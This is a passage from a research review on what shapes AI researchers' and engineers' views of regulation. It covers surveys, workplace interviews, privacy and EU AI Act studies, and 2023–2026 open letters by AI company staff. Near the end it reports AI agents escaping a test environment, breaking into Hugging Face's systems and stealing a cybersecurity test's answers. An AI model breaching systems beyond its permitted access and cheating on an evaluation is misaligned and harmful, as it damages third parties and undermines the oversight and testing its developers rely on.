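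Researchers support regulation less than the public does where they see less danger. In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, 46% of researchers and 59% of the public thought AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it. 41% of researchers and 66% of the public supported regulating AI with subjective experience now.

The gap in support was therefore wider where the gap in perceived risk was wider. This evidence is weak because it rests on two comparisons between groups that differ in many other ways. It also does not show whether the individual researchers who see the most risk are the ones who support rules.

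### Belief that AGI is inevitable

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches humans across most tasks. O'Donovan and colleagues did not define the term when they asked respondents whether AGI was inevitable. About 51% agreed, 24% disagreed and 25% did neither. Respondents could have had different systems and dates in mind. In a separate survey that the team summarises, 76% of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence thought scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. Someone could agree with that and still think AGI inevitable by another route.

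Researchers who considered AGI inevitable were more likely than other researchers to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% vs. 1%) and less likely to name hype (2% vs. 10%). They were also much more likely to agree that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, which seems to conflict with their greater worry about extinction.

The conflicting views may belong to different people. If the people who answered the open question divided in the same way as the whole sample, about 1,900 of them thought AGI inevitable, and only about 95 of those named existential risk or alignment, so the believers who want speed could be almost entirely outside that group. Belief in AGI would then raise the stakes for everyone who holds it, making some want to move faster and others worry about the risks.

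Some researchers may hold both views. A person who is sure that someone will build AGI might want the builder to be a careful company or a democratic country, and so want that builder to move fast. Belief in inevitability can also make rules seem pointless, as it did for the cypherpunks, who argued that no state could stop encryption. O'Donovan and colleagues do not report how belief in AGI relates to support for any particular rule, and the belief could plausibly raise or lower that support.

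### Employer, gender and politics

Experts who work for companies are more likely to trust companies to develop and use AI responsibly. In Pew's survey, 39% of experts in the private sector had little or no confidence in American companies to do so, compared with 60% of those at colleges and universities. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in firms were more likely to say the public worries too much about AI's risks. They were also slightly more likely to name hype (7% against 4%) or jobs (9% against 7%) as their main concern.

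These differences do not seem to extend to regulation. Pew's academic and industry experts had similar views on whether the government could regulate AI effectively. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, the difference between academic and industry researchers on consent for training data was not statistically significant. The consent question is the clearest test of an employer effect, because a consent rule would burden AI companies and their researchers might be expected to resist it. But "industry" includes many firms that only use AI, so the result may not hold for staff at AI labs.

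Academic and industry researchers were also about equally likely to think that computer scientists were best placed to understand AI's risks. This belief would favour self-regulation or a regulator staffed by experts.

Women in the field are more cautious than men. Pew found that 30% of female experts and 53% of male experts were more excited than concerned about AI, a wider gap than among the public. In O'Donovan and colleagues' sample, 8% of women and 4% of men named bias as their main worry. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, men rated it less important that companies and governments carefully manage AI's problems, from surveillance to accidents. That comparison depends on few women, since 91% of the respondents were men.

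There is less evidence on whether women also want more regulation. Almost everyone in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey thought regulators should consider how AI affects different groups, and women agreed more strongly than men. But a person could hold this view without wanting any new rules.

To test what predicts support, Dreksler and colleagues ran regressions that included age, gender, religiosity, politics and use of generative AI. Women were more likely to support immediate regulation of AI with subjective experience, but also more likely to support passing no regulation at all. The sample had few women, and each respondent saw only some of the statements, so at least one of these results is probably due to chance.

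Their regressions also provide the most direct evidence on politics. Among the American public, people further to the right were less likely to support regulating now and more likely to want governments to do nothing. The published discussion mentions no such link among AI researchers. Right-leaning researchers did care more about protecting the welfare of businesses, which one might expect to make them oppose regulation.

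A small sample could easily miss a modest effect, and economic conservatism did predict opposition to regulation among nanoscientists. Conservative researchers may also have had no ready-made opinion about a law for conscious machines, because it is not yet a familiar party issue. Bao and colleagues also examined political ideology, but as a predictor of how scientists saw AI's risks and benefits.

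Researchers who used generative AI more were not significantly more likely to oppose regulation. They were more likely to want developers to try to build AI with subjective experience, which was the only significant link with use in this part of the survey. Religious researchers were more likely to want governments to encourage such systems, whereas religious members of the public were more likely to want regulation and bans.

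### Familiarity with safety arguments

AI researchers do not always know the arguments of AI safety specialists. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field asked 111 AI experts about safety concepts and common objections to them. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as avoiding being switched off.

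The experts fell into two broad camps, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with safety concepts. Field infers that communication about AI safety should start with teaching these concepts.

The causation may run the other way. Researchers who are already worried have more reason to read about safety, and those who find the first few arguments unconvincing may stop before they meet the technical terms. Where researchers work or who their friends are could also explain both their worry and their familiarity with the terms. To test whether the arguments change researchers' minds, a survey team could give the arguments to half of a random sample and compare the two halves some months later.

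Although few respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. A researcher can fear a catastrophe caused by hackers or a faulty power grid without knowing any theory of how AI systems might resist control. The survey's published summary covers familiarity and concern, which are not the same as support for a law.

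Bao's dissertation found that AI scientists who read social science research on AI were more likely to want citizens, users and civic groups to have a say in regulation. People who already favour public involvement may be drawn to such research, so this does not show that reading it changed their views. Support for public involvement also does not indicate how strict they think the rules should be.

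### Interviews with AI lab staff

No 2026 survey of AI lab staff appears to be available. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, describes a letter that 1,134 AI company employees signed in July 2026, but a petition cannot show what share of staff agree with it. The nearest substitute is *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, for which Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including seven who worked at AI labs and four who had left them. They had invited 182 people, many of them chosen for their work on AI systems that improve themselves or help with research.

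Field and colleagues asked 25 participants about AI that can do the work of AI researchers. Such systems might build better systems, which would then build even better ones. Twenty of the participants considered this one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But the group was divided on "red lines", meaning limits that should trigger a major response from developers or governments if AI crosses them.

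Their objections were mostly practical:

- A precise limit, such as a score on a test, can drift away from the danger it is supposed to detect, while a vague one is impossible to apply.
- Checking that companies comply would be very hard. One lab researcher called it "a nightmare".
- A limit set too early could block useful work, and one set too late would do nothing. Another lab researcher expected limits chosen now to look "pretty silly" in hindsight.

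Even people who favoured red lines saw problems with them. A former lab researcher called such a rule "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", because it is crude but everyone can see what it requires. Few of these objections resemble the cypherpunks' claim that the state has no right to decide. The closest came from participants who thought enforcement would need authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance.

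Some participants preferred disclosure to fixed limits. They suggested requiring companies to report how far they had automated their own research, and giving outsiders more information about systems that companies use internally but do not release. The paper's abstract reports that almost all participants favoured measures based on transparency, but its results section counts five who clearly preferred them to fixed limits. Both could be true, since someone can favour disclosure without preferring it to fixed limits, but the count of five is the better measure of how many saw disclosure as an alternative.

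The interviews covered 25 people, recruited partly through personal contacts, so they cannot show how common any view is. But they show why worry imperfectly predicts support for a specific rule. A researcher alarmed by self-improving AI may reject a red line because they have thought about the problem long enough to doubt that one would work.

### Whether closeness brings uncertainty

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that their survey supports MacKenzie's idea of the certainty trough, writing that there is "more uncertainty among the researchers who are closest to the technology".

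Their published results do not establish this. They show that researchers have many different worries, but each researcher could still be certain about their own. The team asked how much each respondent's job involved AI, and 75% answered "mostly". The paper does not report how that group's certainty compared with everyone else's, which would have been a reasonable test. The survey also covered researchers, not the executives or investors whom MacKenzie would expect to be most confident.

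A few questions from these surveys measure uncertainty more directly, and they allow a comparison with the public.

| Measure | AI researchers or experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Did not know what permission companies should need for training data (O'Donovan and colleagues) | 5% | 25% |
| Unsure whether AI will benefit or harm them personally (McClain and colleagues) | 9% | 33% |
| Unsure whether to worry more about too much or too little regulation (McClain and colleagues) | 21% | 16% |
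| Average confidence in own forecast of when AI will have subjective experience (Dreksler and colleagues) | 52% | 53% |

Researchers were more certain than the public about training data and their own prospects, slightly less certain about regulation, and equally confident in their forecasts about subjective experience. The public is a poor substitute for MacKenzie's managers, and "don't know" may mean only that someone has never thought about the question. Still, people who know the technology well were not generally more doubtful.

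The interviews with lab staff fit the trough even less well. Most researchers at AI labs saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. One former lab researcher said this confidence came from watching progress repeatedly disprove the sceptics' arguments. Participants also said that people who believe strongly in AI often leave universities to join the labs. More sceptical participants added that labs depend on investors and have an incentive to exaggerate.

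Lab researchers are hard to place on MacKenzie's curve because they make the technology but are also committed to its success.

### Evidence for each predictor

Direct evidence here comes from surveys of AI researchers that measured both the trait and support for some form of regulation. Indirect evidence concerns a related attitude, such as worry or trust, or comes from another group of people.

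| Predictor | Direct evidence | Indirect evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | None found | Researchers and the public differed more over regulation where they differed more over danger (McClain and colleagues; Dreksler and colleagues). Nanoscientists who saw more risk wanted more regulation. |
| Belief that AGI is inevitable | None found | Believers were more likely to worry about existential risk and also to want faster development (O'Donovan and colleagues). |
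| Employer | No significant difference between industry and universities on consent for training data (O'Donovan and colleagues) | Experts in industry trusted companies more, but the two groups had similar views of the government (McClain and colleagues). |
| Gender | Women agreed more strongly that regulators should consider different groups (O'Donovan and colleagues), but results on regulating now were contradictory (Dreksler and colleagues). | Women were less excited about AI (McClain and colleagues) and thought it more important to manage its problems (Zhang and colleagues). |
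| Politics | No reported link with views on governing AI that has subjective experience (Dreksler and colleagues) | Economically conservative nanoscientists were more opposed to regulation. |
| Familiarity with safety arguments | None found | The least concerned experts were the least familiar with safety concepts (*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*). |

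## How work inside technology companies shapes views of rules

Few engineers read statutes. They are more likely to encounter a rule as a form, a score that a model has to reach or a review that might delay a release, and they judge the rule by that experience. Surveys can record whether engineers approve of a rule, but not how it reached them. Most research on this relies on interviews, because technology companies rarely give outsiders the years of access that a university gave Huising and Silbey to its laboratories. Interviewees may remember themselves as more principled, or more helpless, than they seemed to their colleagues.

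### Launches, metrics and reorganisations

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of whom had worked on making technology companies' AI products fairer or safer. The researchers approached more than 150 people, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. Those who agreed may have been unusually frustrated.

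Most product teams were friendly to ethics staff and said they wanted to help. Conflict arose when advice threatened a launch date. Teams often asked for a review only after they had trained a model, when there was little time to change it. An engineer whose work is always reviewed just before a deadline will tend to see reviews as a cause of delay, though the same advice might have taken almost no extra time to follow at the design stage.

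Companies judge product teams by figures such as revenue and monthly users, so ethics staff had to argue in figures too. One intern's team had to look for proof that the company would lose more money by leaving its platform alone than by slowing it down, but he never saw evidence that strong. When another interviewee recommended tools for testing a model's performance across demographic groups, engineers asked what score they needed: "Is it 80%? 85%?" Often no law or standard set one. Engineers need to know when a task is finished, so the question is not a sign of hostility. But it suggests that they would accept a law with a pass mark more readily than a general duty to be fair, even if the pass mark were a poor measure of fairness.

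Frequent reorganisations made the work harder, because ethics staff had little formal authority and relied on personal relationships. The intern had three bosses in three months. Unlike Boeing's authorised representatives, who make approval findings for a regulator, most of these ethics staff could only advise. One left his job because he expected to become the whistleblower if something went wrong, and he would have had no protection. Ali and colleagues also wrote to ten product managers at large technology companies. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company.

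The interviewees agreed that regulation would make company leaders take ethics more seriously, especially if it came with fines. Several wanted legal standards for questions they were answering alone, such as how much less accurate a useful model may be for one group than for another. Their main worry was uniform rules, such as requiring every platform to collect demographic data about its users. Ethics staff would gain authority from regulation, so their support for it does not show what product engineers think.

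### Responsibility displacement

Responsibility displacement means accepting that a technology could do harm while treating that harm as the responsibility of someone else in the system. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, found it throughout their interviews with 27 people who build AI in companies, universities and open-source projects. They link it to modularity, which means building software from separate parts so that an engineer can work on one without understanding the rest. Modularity makes large systems manageable, but it encourages engineers to think they are responsible only for their own part.

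Suppose a retailer uses software to rank job applicants, and the software ranks women lower than equally qualified men. Three people contributed to this result, and each has a reason to think the problem is someone else's responsibility.

| Person | Reason for looking elsewhere | What the person could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Model builder, who trained a general language model | Cannot foresee everything people will build with it | Test for common biases and publish the results |
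| Product engineer, who turned the model into a ranking tool | Did not train the model and does not decide whom to hire | Submit identical applications under men's and women's names and compare the rankings |
| Customer, the retailer's head of hiring | Bought the tool from experts and cannot inspect it | Ask for test results before buying, and monitor who gets interviews |

Each reason is true. To tell displacement from a sensible division of labour, one has to ask what each person knows and can change. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes a similar basis for law, under which responsibility would depend on each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. By that standard the product engineer has the weakest excuse, because she knows what the tool is for and can alter it. The customer's excuse depends on the supplier, because a business that uses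 AI may not know about a risk that its suppliers keep confidential or have not noticed, or that appears only when their products interact.

In interviews, some researchers and engineers distanced themselves from harm their work might cause. A researcher who had developed a general way to improve models saw no special danger in it. Another interviewee compared such work to making machinery for pipes that someone else turns into gun barrels. An engineer who assembled translation demonstrations from existing parts said the final responsibility lay with the client. In an earlier study of developers, *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), respondents were committed to preventing harm but ultimately passed responsibility to their users. One who worked on healthcare AI felt more personally responsible, which suggests that developers feel more responsible when they can picture the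 person at risk.

Seeing the evidence directly had a similar effect on one of Widder and Nafus's interviewees. A client wanted her team to build software for "object tracking" and supplied videos of garment workers on shifts from six in the morning to nine at night. When she watched the videos, she realised that the software would report the workers for taking breaks. Her team kept giving the project low priority until the client withdrew.

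Displacing responsibility can also hide disagreement about regulation. Most of the AI researchers in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey wanted the creators of AI systems held responsible for their effects. A model builder and a product engineer could both agree, each thinking of the other as the creator, and then oppose any bill that made them responsible. Poor records make the dispute hard to settle. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment in which few companies keep the documents that would show where a failure began.

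### Concern without power

Many engineers see a harm as their concern but still cannot stop it. Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, surveyed 115 software engineers about ethical concerns at work and interviewed 21 of them. The most common concerns were military uses (17 people), privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11). The researchers recruited people through social media, programming forums and a developer meetup, so the study cannot show how common such concerns are. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports a separate survey in which over half of 421 developers had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, which suggests that such concerns are widespread.

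Whether an engineer got anywhere depended largely on how much of the business the concern threatened:

- **A bug.** An engineer noticed a problem in software that simulated lifting cranes. After several well-publicised crane accidents, everyone was anxious to get the simulations right, and an investigation traced the problem to a data entry error.
- **A feature.** The same engineer was later told to round off the coordinates of properties, which would have wrongly denied some owners insurance. He suggested a third answer, "maybe", for properties near a boundary. The client said she did not care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he resigned.
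- **The whole business.** An engineer at a payday lender objected to payday lending. He saw no point in raising it, because he would have been asking the founders to close the company.

Some engineers presented ethical concerns as practical problems. One worried that software for identifying faces would help with surveillance. He raised this with his managers but argued mainly that the team was too small for the project, and he proposed an easier one that only checked whether two pictures showed the same person. The managers could agree without deciding whether identifying strangers was acceptable.

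Engineers needed money or confidence to openly refuse work. An engineer on a hospital project told his manager to fire him rather than make him rush out an update that might endanger patients, and management reconsidered. Others had families to support and could not easily risk their jobs. Migrants on American work visas may have to leave the country if they lose their job and do not quickly find another. Some projects ended when the one person they depended on resigned, but in other cases the company hired a replacement.

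These engineers' silence at work is weak evidence of how they view regulation. The payday lender's engineer thought that anyone with such a concern should take it to legislators or the courts. Another interviewee asked a client for detailed requirements because he planned to show them to the FBI, though he never did. Both saw the law as a possible remedy for something they could not change from inside.

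### How companies absorb ethics work

Some companies respond to public criticism by making an employee responsible for ethics. For *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) interviewed 17 such "ethics owners" and outspoken employees at companies with more than 1,000 staff, and drew on their own fieldwork in the industry. They argue that three beliefs common in Silicon Valley change ethics work to suit the company.

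One belief is meritocracy, the idea that the most able people have earned the right to decide. People who hold it can easily dismiss officials who struggle with technical details. At industry events, the researchers routinely heard people describe ethics as self-regulation that would prevent government rules, a hope that molecular biologists shared in the 1970s. Another belief is that technology can solve social problems, which leads people to look for the right checklist or piece of software when the question is who might suffer. The third is faith in the market, which leads people to welcome ethics as long as it doesn't reduce profit.

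An executive complained that a company following rules that "don't even exist" would be at a disadvantage. This is an argument against one company restraining itself alone, but it is also a good argument for a law, which would bind its competitors too. Some interviewees wanted more regulation and oversight.

Metcalf and colleagues accept that the people they met are sincere, but worry that a completed checklist can create the impression that ethics "has been done". They also observe that companies seldom discuss products they decided not to launch. Competitors therefore learn from scandals but rarely from good decisions, and outsiders, including researchers, may underestimate how often ethics staff succeed.

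Ali and colleagues likewise think "ethics washing" (a false show of concern) is too simple an explanation, because ethics staff do sometimes change products. One interviewee rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and told them she was there to help make a better product. This approach works when unfairness is also a defect, as when a speech recogniser fails on some accents, but it is less useful against a profitable product that works as its designers intended.

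### Shared beliefs in the AI safety community

Engineers also learn about risk from people outside their company. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied people who want to prevent advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. They call this group an epistemic community, meaning that its members share values and methods of producing knowledge. In their account, online forums, career advice, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions hold the community together.

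They illustrate the process with an imaginary computer science student who worries about the ethics of AI. The student joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows online debates about humanity's future and takes a job building language models, hoping to reduce the danger. After work, the student reads safety research on the same forums. The example involves both selection and socialisation, since the group attracts people who are already concerned and then gives them a common vocabulary, a career and colleagues who share their fears.

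Members of the AI safety community now work in companies, universities and policy organisations. Ahmed and colleagues argue that anyone judging the community's claims needs to understand the culture that produced them. If a company researcher, an academic and a government adviser recommend the same rule, they may have reached that view through the same forum, so a legislator should not count them as three independent opinions. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that the field may have lost some of academia's strengths by building its own intellectual world.

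Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, answers critics of AI safety in general. Häggström, a mathematician who mainly sympathizes with the safety side, argues that the critics should say what is wrong with the case for catastrophic risk. In brief, the case is that people may soon build machines far better than humans at whatever it takes to gain control of the world, and that these machines may pursue goals harmful to people unless someone prevents this. He finds that critics rarely say which step is mistaken.

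Critics also complain that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms such as biased software. Häggström replies that attention to one problem can increase attention to the other. He cites an analysis by Grunewald, which found that AI ethics gained attention and resources after worries about extinction made headlines in spring 2023. He also cites an experiment by Friedrich in which reading about AI safety increased support for dealing with present harms. He accepts that neither is conclusive.

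Ahmed and colleagues' account helps explain why two engineers with the same training and employer may disagree about a safety rule if only one of them spends evenings on the forums. The fact that people learned a belief from one another does not show that it is false. Product teams also pick up beliefs this way, including the belief that a launch cannot wait.

### Privacy law inside companies

Privacy staff can cite a binding law, which most of the ethics staff in these studies could not, so privacy is a good test of what difference a binding rule makes. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, requires companies to have a lawful reason for using personal data, to collect no more than they need and to build protection into their products. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

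Engineers' complaints about privacy law are mostly about how to apply it. Bednar, Spiekermann and Langheinrich interviewed six senior engineers for *Engineering Privacy by Design* (2019). The engineers tended to feel little responsibility for privacy or control over it, and dealing with lawyers frustrated them. In 2021, Alhazmi and Arachchilage found that some developers did not know the GDPR's principles, while others knew them but not how to implement them in software. Sirur, Nurse and Webb interviewed organisations around the time the GDPR took effect. Large organisations generally found compliance reasonable, but small ones that had paid little attention to data protection struggled.

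The law has also made privacy easier to talk about. Nearly half of Widder and Nafus's interviewees brought up privacy laws or similar rules, which gave them a shared language for some harms but not others. One engineer complained that a privacy questionnaire asked how his company secured its stored data, a detail he considered immaterial and only the IT department knew. But the form had revealed that a team using recordings of people's speech did not know how well the company protected them.

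Legal scholars disagree about how much such work achieves. For their 2015 book *Privacy on the Ground*, Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed leading corporate privacy officers in the United States and four European countries, and found that many in the United States and Germany had real influence over company strategy. They attributed some of the American officers' influence to the vagueness of the law. The Federal Trade Commission could punish "unfair or deceptive" practices without publishing a complete list of them, so companies needed an expert to anticipate what it would object to. Laws that forced companies to disclose data breaches also helped, because companies that saw a rival embarrassed by a breach had good reason to fund their own privacy officer's work.

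Ari Waldman interviewed people lower in the hierarchy for his 2018 article *Designing Without Privacy* and found that the privacy officers' ambitions rarely reached them. Engineers tended to equate privacy with giving users notice or keeping hackers out. In his 2021 book *Industry Unbound*, he argues that companies turn privacy law into assessments, training sessions and audits that display compliance while data collection continues. Even committed privacy staff can serve this process, because they learn to treat privacy as a legal risk to the company.

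Part of the difference comes from whom the scholars interviewed. A privacy officer may have persuaded the board to take privacy seriously while the company's engineers know it only as a form to fill in. But the scholars also disagree about the discretion that vague laws allow. Bamberger and Mulligan think it lets capable professionals go beyond the minimum, while Waldman thinks it lets companies decide what counts as compliance. Interviews alone cannot settle this, because the most important outcome is whether products collect less data. Many of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed, however, saw formal privacy and security checks as a model for AI ethics, so a procedure that Waldman considers hollow can look like progress to people who have none.

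### Early studies of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which sets stricter duties for riskier uses of AI, entered into force in August 2024, and its first requirements took effect in early 2025. Studies of the practitioners who must apply it are small, and several focus on compliance tools rather than on whether the law is justified.

| Study | Participants | What the researchers examined |
|---|---|---|
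| *How Do Companies Manage the Environmental Sustainability of AI?* (2025) | 11 interviewees | Efforts to reduce AI's environmental impact, and the influence of EU rules on them |
| *Self-Service or Not?* (2026) | 11 practitioners in the observed phase | How people use a tool to classify their own AI systems under the act |
| *From Obligation to Specification* (2026) | 15 professionals | Readiness for the act, the effort of complying and the acceptance of AI tools that check requirements |
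| *Operationalizing the EU AI Act in Agile Software Development* (2026) | 11 interviewees | A guideline that turns the act's duties into tasks for software teams |

The interviews for the 2025 study took place before the act entered into force, so participants were predicting its effects. By 2026, 11 of the 15 professionals (73%) were working on projects that the act affected. These findings don't show whether engineers have come to support the act, and nobody appears to have asked practitioners the same questions before and after it applied to them.

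How a system is classified determines which duties apply to it. In *Self-Service or Not?*, at least two researchers watched each of the 11 practitioners classify a real system. Someone working alone with a launch date approaching would have more reason to choose the category that requires the least work.

Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) note in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* that small businesses and individual developers often lack the legal expertise to interpret the act. Small companies had the same difficulty with the GDPR. Automated checkers are meant to interpret the act for them, but Tao and colleagues found that the checkers vary greatly in quality and are useful only for early orientation. Checkers also give busy engineers one more way to shift responsibility, because they can attribute a low-risk classification to the software.

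### When a rule gives engineers leverage

A law might require a company to keep a completed fairness assessment on file for a tool that ranks job applicants. If the product engineer fills in the assessment the day before the launch and nobody reads it, she learns that the law is about completing forms.

The other law requires the company to compare the tool's rankings of men and women before selling it and to name an employee who can hold back the release. The company must also give customers the results, so they can no longer claim that they did not know about a problem. Inspectors can repeat the test, and the fine for skipping it is larger than the profit from launching a month early. If the engineer finds a problem under this law, she no longer has to prove that fairness will increase revenue, because she can say that the company is not allowed to sell the tool yet.

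The second law works because it applies while the design can still change, gives someone the authority to stop the work and lets an outsider see the answer. If no outsider sees it, that authority may be only formal. At the university that Huising and Silbey observed, the prospect of inspection was essential to compliance. In the crane case, public accidents put similar pressure on the company without any new rule.

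How precise a law should be depends on whom it is meant to strengthen. A vague duty helped the privacy officers Bamberger and Mulligan studied, who had access to senior management and the standing to interpret the duty. A junior engineer is probably better off with a specific number, because she can point to it without having to win an argument about what fairness means. But her colleagues may stop improving the tool once it meets that number.

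The engineer at the payday lender objected to the loans themselves, so only a law restricting them would have met his concern. His employer could have followed a well-designed procedure, testing its software, documenting the results and passing every inspection, and still made the same loans.

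## Public statements by AI company staff and what counts as a shift

Engineers who object to a company's whole direction can also say so in public, and staff at AI companies have signed several open letters since 2023. One in June 2024 had 13 signatories, and a statement two years later had more than 1,300. A letter can gain signatures without anyone changing their mind, so the increase doesn't by itself show that the people who build AI have become more supportive of regulating it.

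### Three ways to gain signatures

More signatures can mean that people have changed their minds, that people have joined or left, or that the same people have become more willing to speak publicly. If a lab has 1,000 staff, 200 of whom support a licensing law, and one in ten of those supporters signs a letter, the letter gets 20 signatures. The table shows three ways a similar letter could get 60 signatures two years later.

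| What happened | Staff who support the law | Supporters who sign | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 200 of 1,000 | 10% | 20 |
| 400 opponents change their minds | 600 of 1,000 | 10% | 60 |
| 400 opponents leave and supporters replace them | 600 of 1,000 | 10% | 60 |
| Nobody's view changes, but signing feels safer | 200 of 1,000 | 30% | 60 |

An outsider sees only the last column. The lab could also get 60 signatures by tripling in size while support stayed at 20%. This matters because the industry has hired very quickly.

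Readiness to speak can change abruptly because people watch their colleagues. Suppose that 100 researchers all support a law and are asked to sign a letter backing it. One will sign regardless, another will sign once one colleague has, a third once two have, and so on up to the last, who waits for the other 99. All 100 end up signing. But if the second researcher waits for two colleagues instead of one, only the first signs, even though the group's opinion of the law is the same. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described this kind of chain reaction in 1978.

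### From extinction risk to a state bill

In May 2023, more than 350 AI executives, researchers and engineers signed a one-sentence statement calling for "the risk of extinction from AI" to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that the signatories included top executives from three leading AI companies. One purpose, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, was to create "common knowledge" of how many experts take the worst dangers seriously. People who know that others share their concern should find it easier to speak up. But the statement proposed no rule, so a signatory could oppose every AI law without contradicting it.

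In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The letter asked AI companies to support "a culture of open criticism" and not to retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). It was therefore a request for self-regulation, although its signatories plainly distrusted their employers. Six of the 13 signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

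That September, more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies signed a letter urging California's governor to sign SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut a model down. The governor vetoed it. The letter is the clearest evidence of support for regulation in the sequence, because its signatories endorsed a particular bill. Those who worked at OpenAI, Google or Meta were also contradicting their employers, which opposed the bill.

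These letters asked for different things, so their signature counts do not form a trend. A person who fears extinction may still think a California bill is the wrong response.

### What "Pacing the Frontier" asks for

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which employees of AI companies published on 28 July, has far more signatures than the letters of 2024 but makes a milder request than the SB 1047 letter. Its argument has five steps:

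1. The leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.
2. Automated research might improve AI faster than people can learn to understand or control it.
3. Society may therefore need the option to buy time.
4. Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.
5. Nobody yet has the tools to slow everyone down together.

The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to create "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They do not specify a limit, endorse a bill, or ask anyone to slow down now. A signature therefore shows support for preparing to regulate, and someone who hopes the tools will never be used could sincerely sign.

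A technical tool would have to show whether companies were keeping to an agreement. The blogger thezvi's post about the statement, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, points to research from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superhuman AI. The researchers found that others can exactly reproduce a model's internal calculations if the developer reports enough information. An inspector could perhaps rerun a sample of a company's calculations and check them against what it declared. Governance tools would have to specify who may order a slowdown and what happens to a country that cheats.

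### Why it came in July

Two events that summer made the statement timely. On 4 June, Anthropic became the first leading lab to call explicitly for a coordinated way to pause AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The company revealed that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of its code and warned that AI might soon build its own successors with little human oversight. It wanted the world to "have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", as quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

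On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test and stole the answers, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to the test.

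*Pacing the Frontier* appeared a week later. The signatories' comments suggest that automated research mattered more to its success than the intrusion did. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved the statement's signatures and comments on launch day. At least a dozen of the 70 comments mention the automation of AI research or AI that improves itself, and only one names Hugging Face. This is partly because the statement is about automated research. The organisers had probably also begun drafting before 21 July, in which case the intrusion may have affected the number of signatures more than the statement's content.

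### What the signatories disagree about

The comments that akrolsmir saved reveal disagreements that the statement's wording conceals.

| Question | One signatory's view | Another signatory's view |
|---|---|---|
| Is a slowdown needed soon? | David Clyde of OpenAI is afraid of every path he sees without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. | Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic does not think the current pace is dangerous yet. |
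| Could pacing do harm? | Luke Bennett of Anthropic sees nothing to lose from slowing down collectively. | Danny Sawyer of Google thinks a careless attempt could do more harm than good. |
| Who should move first? | Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wants binding regulation now. | John Schulman of Thinking Machines wants labs to start designing mechanisms before the government gets involved. |
| What about China? | Michael Thiessen of Google wants to work with China, which he believes is willing. | Dylan Moore of OpenAI wants the US to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advance. |

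Some signatories mean different things by slowing down. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thinks the world may urgently want a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban. Grace Atwood of Anthropic would keep the pace of research and move more of it into safety. Lauren Deason of Meta wrote that people need much more clarity about what the ability to pace AI would involve.

Outsiders have therefore described the group in incompatible ways. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that he had talked to many signatories and "they don't want a pause". Leo Gao, who signed from OpenAI, wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". Only about 6% of signatories commented publicly, and they probably have stronger views than the rest, so the comments show the range of opinions but not how common each one is. Some signatories would almost certainly not support a bill that actually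 limited the speed of AI development.

### What the signing rates can show

The researcher Andrew Trask compared the signatures on the evening of the launch with each company's headcount on LinkedIn. thezvi reproduces his figures.

| Company | Signatures | LinkedIn headcount | Signing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

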